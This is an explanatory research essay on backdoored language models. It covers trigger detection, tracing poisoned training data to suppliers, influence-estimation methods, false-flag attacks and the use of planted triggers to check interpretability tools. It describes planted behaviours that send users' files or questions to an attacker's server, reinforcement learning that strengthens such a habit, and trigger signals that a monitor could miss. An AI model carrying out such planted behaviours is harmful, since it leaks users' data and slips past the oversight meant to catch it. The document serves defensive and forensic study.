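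Random testing is better at ruling out planted behaviors that sometimes activate without their trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, behaviors with five-word triggers activated falsely on about 0.1% of ordinary requests. At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce about ten false activations, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000.

Some scanners do not readily label a model clean. One described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labeled all three backdoored models in a test as backdoored and all five clean ones as "suspicious". The three correct detections are weak evidence that the scanner is reliable, since one that catches only 37% of backdoored models would catch all three 5% of the time.

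An auditor can make a stronger claim about a limited class of triggers. For example, they could put each of the 49,152 tokens in the capital-city model's vocabulary in front of 100 questions, which would take about 4.9 million runs. They could then report that no single token in that position made the model agree with more than half of the wrong suggestions. This result would apply only to the questions and triggers tested, so a longer phrase might still work.

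### When a working trigger is enough

A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need to know where a behavior came from. Suppose a short phrase makes the model send a user's files to an outside server, and an attacker could put that phrase on a web page the model reads. The developer has good reason to withhold the model whether somebody planted the behavior or it arose by accident. Engineers can also use the phrase to test a repair.

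A rule against releasing any model with a working trigger would be too strict, since ordinary models have triggers that nobody planted. The developer also has to consider how much harm the payload could do, how easily an attacker could find a trigger, and whether the attacker could get it into the model's input.

If the concern is tampering itself, the decision to reject a model depends on the probability of tampering and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose using a tampered model would cost a company 20 times as much as rejecting a clean one. The company should then reject a model when the probability of tampering is above $1/21$, or about 4.8%. If that probability starts at 1%, an alarm from Piccolo raises it to 17%, so the company should reject the model. An alarm from DBS raises it to only 4%, which isn't quite enough. But 17% would be a poor basis for accusing the supplier of sabotage,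 because the model is still much more likely to be clean.

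## Tracing a behavior to training data or to a person

A company that suspects sabotage can try to attribute a planted behavior to three different things:

- particular training examples that taught the model the behavior
- the supplier of those examples, or the stage of training that used them
- a person who intended the result

To trace the capital-city model's behavior to training examples, an investigator needs the training file and a way to test how those examples affected the model. Naming a supplier also requires a record of where the examples came from. Accusing a person requires evidence of what that person knew and intended, because a supplier can pass on a poisoned file in good faith.

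None of these attributions requires the exact trigger. An investigator can start from one bad answer and find the examples behind it, an upload log can identify the supplier, and a confession can identify the person. Knowing the trigger is also not enough, because the word "ledger" appears in Khilar's harmless decoys as well as in the altered examples, and some triggers appear nowhere in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts without including either in the training text. They used gradients to craft other text that had this effect, using less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

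### Removing examples and retraining

The most direct way to test whether a group of examples caused a behavior is to train the model again without them. *GUDA* (2026), which is about image generators, defines a group's influence by comparing the original model with one trained on all the data except that group.

The result of the but-for test depends on how many examples are removed. The capital-city model learned its trigger from about 250 altered examples. Removing one would change almost nothing, because the model would still learn the same rule from the others, so no single example passes the test. Removing all of them would eliminate the behavior, but the investigator doesn't know which examples they are, and there are far too many possible groups to try.

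Even testing single examples takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) describes training GPT2-small, an early language model, once on a full set of 1,024 text sequences and once more for each of 50 examples, with that example removed. Repeating this with 50 random seeds to average out chance differences took 2,550 training runs.

Retraining also produces a new model, but an incident involves one that already exists. *MAGIC* (2025) instead predicts how the existing model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data.

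Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, found a practical way to search for the right group. Their investigator has the model, all its training data and one input that the model got wrong. The method has four steps:

1. It calculates how forgetting each training example would change the model's weights, and sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster and keep the rest.
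3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the method discards that cluster as innocent.
4. It splits the remaining examples again and stops when it can't discard any more.

In nine tests on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. It raised no false alarms when the wrong answer came from an ordinary error or an adversarial example.

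### Estimating influence without retraining

Other methods estimate each example's influence from gradients. A simple version multiplies two of them:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(q)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell(z)$ is the training error on example $z$, and $\ell(q)$ is the error measured against the bad answer, so it is low when the model gives that answer. If $I$ is positive, a small training step on $z$ makes the bad answer more likely.

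Such estimates can fail badly on backdoors. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three chat models with 7–8 billion weights and ranked the training examples with several existing methods. On a scale where 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, none of these scored above 0.12. The researchers' own method scored 1.00 on all three models. It compares both the model's activations at the end of each prompt and the change in those activations that would make the first token of the answer more likely.

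A benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the failures. The researchers trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When one document taught each fact, a gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. A planted behavior can create both difficulties, since hundreds of examples may teach the same rule and decoys may resemble those examples.

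Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual training error includes a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. If the model has learned to answer "Quito" with a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so the examples that taught it the answer seem to have little influence. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This increased the share of correct documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search also did well, because the invented facts used distinctive words. An investigator who has already recovered "Quartz ledger:" might therefore do best to search the file for it.

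How well a method identifies the responsible training data also depends on what it measures. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer science questions incorrectly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Harmless examples paired the same trigger, in other contexts, with correct answers. The TracIn method scored 0.48 at ranking the poisoned examples using the error over the whole response, and 0.87 using only the model's score for the wrong answer. Removing the tenth of the data ranked highest by the second measure cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. Ranking examples by activation similarity selected the harmless trigger examples about twice as often as chance.

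### From a bad answer to a file

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) traced a code-completion model's insecure suggestions. Most tests had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The 2022 method missed 17–89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack and the security flaw.

The paper's own tool, CodeTracer, needs the fine-tuning files and a reported code suggestion, but not the model's gradients. A language model describes the unsafe behavior in the suggestion, a search finds the 500 files with the most similar code, and the language model then judges whether each file has the same flaw. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files.

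In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, which were only 0.05% of the clean files but about two-thirds of everything it flagged. These false positives hardly matter for cleaning the data, and removing the flagged files cut attack success to 3% or less. They are a serious problem when accusing a person, because CodeTracer flags files by resemblance, and a file in which a careless programmer made the same mistake could look like sabotage.

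Sometimes the training examples responsible for a behavior look harmless, and nobody meant any harm by including them. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that weaken a model's safety training. They ranked the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. Training without the top fifth reduced the success of GCG attacks by up to 22%. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools.

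The method also connected insecure code to the broader harmful behavior that training on it can cause. It separated insecure from secure examples with a ROC-AUC of 0.865 in a Mistral model but only 0.604 in a Qwen model, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the model.

### From a file to a supplier or stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage $S$ as

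$$\tau_S=Y(\text{with }S)-Y(\text{without }S)$$

where $Y$ measures the final model's behavior. They estimate this without retraining, by calculating how each step in the stage would have affected all the later ones.

A similar calculation can compare contributors. In federated learning, several parties train on their own data and send weight changes to a central server. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the server saves some of these changes. After an incident, it calculates how far each party's changes pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

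An honest party can also score highly if its data contains many examples of the class the model wrongly chose. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score for a random input labeled with that class. Honest parties with many such examples score highly on both inputs, while attackers score highly mainly on the input from the incident. Even a correct result identifies only the account that sent the changes, and an outsider may have taken over that account.

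### How much a matching phrase proves

Suppose that 20 suppliers provided a model's training data, exactly one of them planted the behavior, and each is equally likely to be responsible. The odds against supplier A are 19 to 1. An investigator recovers "Quartz ledger:" from the weights and then finds it in A's data. The likelihood ratio measures how much this should change the odds:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{\Pr(\text{phrase in A's data}\mid\text{A planted the behavior})}{\Pr(\text{phrase in A's data}\mid\text{another supplier did})}$$

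If the phrase is certain to be in A's data when A is responsible, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. The denominator depends on how common the phrase is elsewhere. If the investigator searches data from 1,000 unrelated suppliers and never finds the phrase, the rate among innocent suppliers is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and the likelihood ratio is at least 334. If a tenth of other suppliers have the phrase in their data, the ratio is only 10.

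| Situation | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before finding the phrase | – | 5% |
| No other supplier has the phrase | At least 334 | At least 94% |
| A tenth of other suppliers have it | 10 | 34% |
| No other supplier has it, but there is a 5% chance that a guilty rival framed A | At most 20 | At most 51% |

Counting gives the same answer. If a tenth of suppliers use a phrase, about two of the other 19 would use it, so supplier A is one of roughly three suspects.

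This calculation assumes that the investigator has recovered the planted phrase. Another phrase, such as "Marble register:", may work just as well, but a guilty supplier's data is no more likely to contain it than an innocent supplier's. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so finding it in A's data would be no evidence against A.

Trying many phrases makes a chance match likely, as with repeated searches for a trigger. If a weight scan returns 20 candidate phrases and each appears independently in the data of one in ten suppliers, an innocent supplier's data has an 88% chance of containing at least one.

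Copying makes a match harder to interpret. If suppliers A and B both sold the developer the same poisoned public dataset, the phrase is in both files, but it may be that neither supplier wrote it. Removing either file might leave enough altered examples to teach the behavior, so an auditor who tests one file at a time could wrongly conclude that neither contributed to it.

An attacker can also create a false flag, evidence that points to someone else. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad suggestions honestly, but acknowledge that an attacker could invent a report. If the invented suggestion resembled an innocent supplier's code, CodeTracer could wrongly trace it to that supplier. Running the reported prompt through the model would expose a crude fake. Shan and colleagues warn of a subtler attack, in which the model really makes the mistake, but on an input the attacker crafted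 to implicate an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

### When harmless later training strengthens the behavior

The calculation for supplier A also assumed that one party was responsible. An experiment by Lai and colleagues shows how that assumption can fail. They gave Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a much weaker form of the habit from their trigger tests, so that the models forwarded questions to the attacker's server on at most 0.2% of prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They did not alter the questions or the scoring.

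The server returned correct answers, so contacting it raised the model's score, and training strengthened the behavior. By the end of training, the models contacted the server on 40–98% of training questions and 13–30% of new ones. Qwen never contacted it in the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. The same training did not strengthen the behavior in a model with a smaller share of poisoned examples.

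The effect also occurred when the planted habit depended on a trigger. On new questions, Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

In another test, the server added insecure code to its correct answers. Lai and colleagues then counted how often Qwen wrote insecure code on new tasks without contacting the server:

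| | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned examples | 2% | 2% |
| 300 poisoned examples | 6% | 72% |

By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the poisoned examples had an effect of 70 percentage points, because the rate would have been 2% without them. The later training had an effect of 66 points, because the rate would have been 6% without it. These effects add up to 136 points, although the rate rose by only 70. They overlap because each depended on the other, so they can't be treated as shares of the blame. The server was also necessary, and the attacker had to keep it running during the later training.

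The behavior therefore had several causes, but only the attacker intended it. The developer who ran the later training might still be at fault for giving the model internet access without monitoring how the model used it. That depends on what precautions a developer should take, which the percentages don't show.

### Records that would settle the question

Data provenance, a record of who supplied each example and when, is the most useful record for identifying a supplier. It can include a hash of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Dates also help with copied data, since a supplier whose copy arrived first can't have taken it from a later one. Shan and colleagues stress that investigators can assign responsibility only if these records are accurate and hard to tamper with, but they leave open how to ensure this.

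Investigators can use training logs to identify the training stage that introduced a behavior. With the order of the data, the random seeds and saved copies of the model, they can repeat the training without one supplier's examples or one stage. Transcripts of reinforcement learning would have shown Lai and colleagues' models contacting an unfamiliar server, but someone has to know what to look for. An automated reviewer flagged 22 transcripts in a sample, and only one of them contained such a call.

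In a staged audit, the implanter can settle which trigger they intended by committing to it in advance, as the organizers of the $51.2K challenge did. The implanter adds a long random string to the trigger phrase, publishes a hash of the result, and reveals the phrase and the string when the audit ends. The random string prevents auditors from checking guesses against the hash.

A commitment proves which phrase the implanter wrote down, but not that the model learned it. A real attacker has no reason to make a commitment. Provenance records can show that an account uploaded a file, but not who was using the account, whether they knew what the file contained, or why they uploaded it. Bouaziz and colleagues designed their hidden prompts so that data owners could prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The upload log for such a file could look the same as the log for a saboteur's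 file.

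## What planted triggers can show about explanations of model internals

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. These explanations are hard to check because training shaped the parts, so there is no design to compare the explanations with. Planting a behavior seems to provide a check, since the researchers who planted it know the trigger and can test whether someone else finds it with an interpretability tool.

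*What Do You See?* (2020) used this idea to test seven methods that highlight the parts of a picture responsible for a classifier's answer. The researchers planted patches in 36 classifiers and measured how closely the highlighted area overlapped each patch. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used planted triggers to test tools that generate pictures of what a network responds to. People who saw these pictures picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reused these triggers in a public contest. Its organizers call them "a basic sanity check" because some faults in real networks are unlikely to resemble a planted trigger. *AuditBench* applies this approach to chat models.

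### Which answer the implanter knows

The person who plants a behavior knows two of the four things that "the cause" can mean: the intended trigger and the regularity in the training data. To find the other two, the learned condition and the mechanism, they have to experiment on the finished model like anyone else.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open French-English language models in which the developers planted two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. They inserted one into 25,600 English passages that continued in French, and the other into 25,600 that continued in German. Each passage appeared once in training, among trillions of tokens of other text. The French trigger worked on 91.2% of test documents in the smallest model and on 98.9% in the model with 8 billion weights.

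In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues tried the three French trigger words in all six possible orders on the 8-billion-weight model. The planted order worked 98.9% of the time, four other orders 96–97%, and the complete reversal 70%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. The model had therefore learned to respond to something like the three intact words in almost any order.

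If a tool reported exactly that, a grader who requires the planted phrase would mark the accurate description wrong, as with Lelle's adapters. A trigger's position, like its word order, can matter less to the model's behavior than to the implanter. Moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect in the backdoored models that Li and colleagues tested with fragments such as "BadM".

A second tool might return an ordinary French sentence. Adding this sentence to an English passage would probably make the model continue in French, even without a planted trigger. A grader using Hwang and Seok's standard of functional recovery would mark this answer right, but the sentence wouldn't help explain how the model responds to the Latin words.

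### How the French trigger works

Three of Gaperon's developers, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, also co-wrote two 2026 studies of how the triggers work. Both studies rely on activation patching. The researchers run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save its activations. They then run it again with the trigger disrupted, but copy in one saved activation. If the output moves toward French, that activation carries information that matters for the switch to French. They can also copy an activation from the disrupted run into the triggered one to see whether the French disappears.

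Kulumba and colleagues measure the effect using logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Let $D$ be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. Then

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{disrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{disrupted}}}\times100\%$$

$D$ is typically about 5.5 with the trigger and about −2.4 when common English words replace the trigger. If restoring one component raises $D$ to 2.5, the recovery is $4.9/7.9$, or 62%.

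The researchers describe three stages in the model's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31). In layers 3 to 7, attention heads bring information about the trigger's tokens to the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its next token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.

The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. The researchers tested whether it resembles French there by training probes at each layer to distinguish French from English activations. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer but classified triggered text as English through much of the second half of the network.

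In the last layer, the MLP, a component that processes each position separately, turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring only the MLP's output recovers 62% of the effect.

The other study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, covers both triggers and all three model sizes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in each word. They ranked the attention heads by how much patching each one raised the probability of the correct continuation. They made a second ranking without triggers by comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English. Depending on the model and language, the two top-ten lists shared three to six heads. The heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers, were also largely the same, so these heads seem to be part of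 how the model normally selects a language.

| Claim | Test | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers recognize the French trigger | Restore the last position's activations, one layer at a time | Recovery rises steeply between layers 3 and 7 | At layer 3, recovery is 1% if random noise disrupts the trigger and 47% if common words do |
| The signal travels through the last position | Replace that position's activations in a triggered prompt | About 95% of the effect disappears with common words, and all of it with noise | The replacement can also make the output nonsensical |
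| The signal is unlike ordinary French | Apply the language probes | Triggered text looks English in layers 17–26 | This test involves no intervention |
| The last MLP produces the French output | Restore its output | 62% recovery | Attention in layer 17 also recovers 22%, for unknown reasons |
| Triggers use ordinary language heads | Patch heads, then switch off the shared ones | Three to six of the top ten are shared | In the two larger models, switching them off matters for German but hardly at all for French |

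The evidence about the last position is weaker than it looks, because the model computes its next token from the final-layer activations there, so replacing them would remove almost any behavior. The result at layer 5 is more informative. Later layers could still have used information from the trigger's other tokens, but they evidently didn't do so enough to restore the French.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's normal language direction. But they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined after layer 5, so the signal has no stable direction to be orthogonal to in those layers. The probes do show that a monitor looking for ordinary signs of French in the middle layers could miss the trigger.

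The claim about shared heads also needs a better comparison. Lasnier and colleagues calculate that two random sets of ten heads would share almost none. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the important components for different tasks overlap substantially, mainly because the same MLPs are important for most tasks. Comparing the trigger heads with the heads that matter for an unrelated task would show how much of the overlap is specific to language.

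The two studies agree that recognition happens early, and Kulumba and colleagues accept that the last layer processes the trigger and ordinary French in the same way. The studies disagree about the layers in between. Some of the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found most important for the French trigger are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that contributed positively. The studies disrupted the trigger differently and measured different outputs, which may explain the disagreement. The developers' record of what they planted can't settle the disagreement, because it contains only the Latin words and the passages around them.

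### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More experiments might not settle such a disagreement either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability researchers' tests would leave only one explanation of a network's behavior. They trained networks small enough that a computer could check a huge number of candidate explanations.

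One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

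The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labelings, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

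This gives 45,702 explanations of a network with seven neurons, not counting its inputs. Most are incompatible with one another, because they describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different neurons. The count probably overstates how different the explanations are, since two circuits can differ by a single connection that hardly matters. But the two XOR algorithms really are different, and the tests accepted both.

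As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further.

One pragmatic response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

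The pragmatic view works well for an engineer who wants to disable the French trigger, because any intervention that reliably disables it without damaging the model is good enough. It is less helpful to an auditor who reports that the backdoor is in a particular head. If an equally good explanation places the backdoor elsewhere, the report should include both explanations.

Preferring the simplest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation in these experiments. For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. They acknowledge that language models may not have the same problem, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

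### Evidence from language models

Yavuz's 2026 paper *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* suggests that it doesn't disappear. Yavuz gave two-step questions to three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. One was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose first step is to identify the main character, Simba, and whose final answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This usually changed the model's answer to that of the first step, here "Simba", while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

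Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Replacing all 12 neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets, and replacing either one was enough to change the answer. An investigator who found only one subset could easily have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why random neurons are not a sufficient control. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. The comparison with random neurons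 could not distinguish this signal from knowledge about particular capitals.

Circuits with different connections can also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, their tests correctly found two mechanisms.

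Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale analyzed one task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The circuits also worked differently from one another, unlike those that Makou and colleagues compared.

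Mahale studied only one model and one task, so the 73.2% may not apply elsewhere. Even so, an auditor who submits a circuit as evidence should report the settings and whether other reasonable settings give the same result. They should also check whether one circuit is enough. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task.

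### Scoring each claim separately

A test with a planted behavior is more informative if graders score claims about the trigger, the learned condition and the mechanism separately. They could proceed in four steps:

1. The implanter commits to the intended trigger before the test and publishes it afterwards, along with the payload and the training data.
2. Graders run the model on the trigger, its variants, decoys and unrelated phrases to map the learned condition.
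3. They intervene on any mechanism that a tool proposes.
4. They report a separate score for each kind of claim.

For the capital-city model, suppose the second step gives these results:

| Prefix | Share of answers that agree with the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| "Quartz ledger:" | 100% |
| "Quartz ledger" | 97% |
| "QUARTZ LEDGER:" | 94% |
| "Marble register:" | 98% |
| "Ledger quartz:" | 5% |
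| "Quartz tally:" | 2% |
| "Basalt ledger:" | 3% |
| No prefix | 4% |

Three tools then name the condition that sets off the behavior. Graders check each answer against the key, try it on the model, and count how many of the eight results it predicts:

| Tool's answer | Matches the intended trigger | Works | Working prefixes predicted | Other prefixes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly "Quartz ledger:" | Yes | Yes | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
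| "Quartz ledger" with any capitals or punctuation | No, too broad | Yes | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Exactly "Marble register:" | No | Yes | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The first tool's answer is best for finding the implanter's phrase, while the second's best describes the model. A score based only on whether the answer works would rate all three tools equally. Graders should count correct predictions separately for prefixes that trigger the behavior and prefixes that don't, because a tool that always answered "nothing triggers it" would still predict half of the results correctly. They should also choose the prefixes before seeing the tools' answers, since a list with more spelling variants would favor the second tool.

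Suppose a tool also claims that one attention head recognizes the trigger by combining "Quartz" with "ledger". Graders can test this on the question about Peru:

- They run the model with "Quartz ledger:" but replace the head's output with its output after "Basalt ledger:". If the behavior needs this head, the answer should change from "Quito" to "Lima".
- They run the model with "Basalt ledger:" but insert the head's output from the triggered prompt. If the head's signal is enough, the answer should change from "Lima" to "Quito".
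- As a control, they run the triggered prompt but insert the head's output from a triggered question about another country. If the head signals only that the trigger is present, the answer should still be "Quito".
- They ask ordinary questions with the head altered, to check that they haven't simply damaged the model.

The backdoor survived when Khilar reset the weights that Khilar's scan reads, so the first test would rule out those weights as a necessary part of the mechanism. If two heads each pass the second test, graders can accept either as sufficient but should reject a claim that one of them is the only mechanism.

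An explanation method's score on one model may not apply to another with the same planted behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

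Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a test model should keep the general abilities of its base model, because a damaged model is a poor guide to how capable ones work. Even a tool that does well across many planted behaviors might not do as well on behaviors that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this as an unresolved question.
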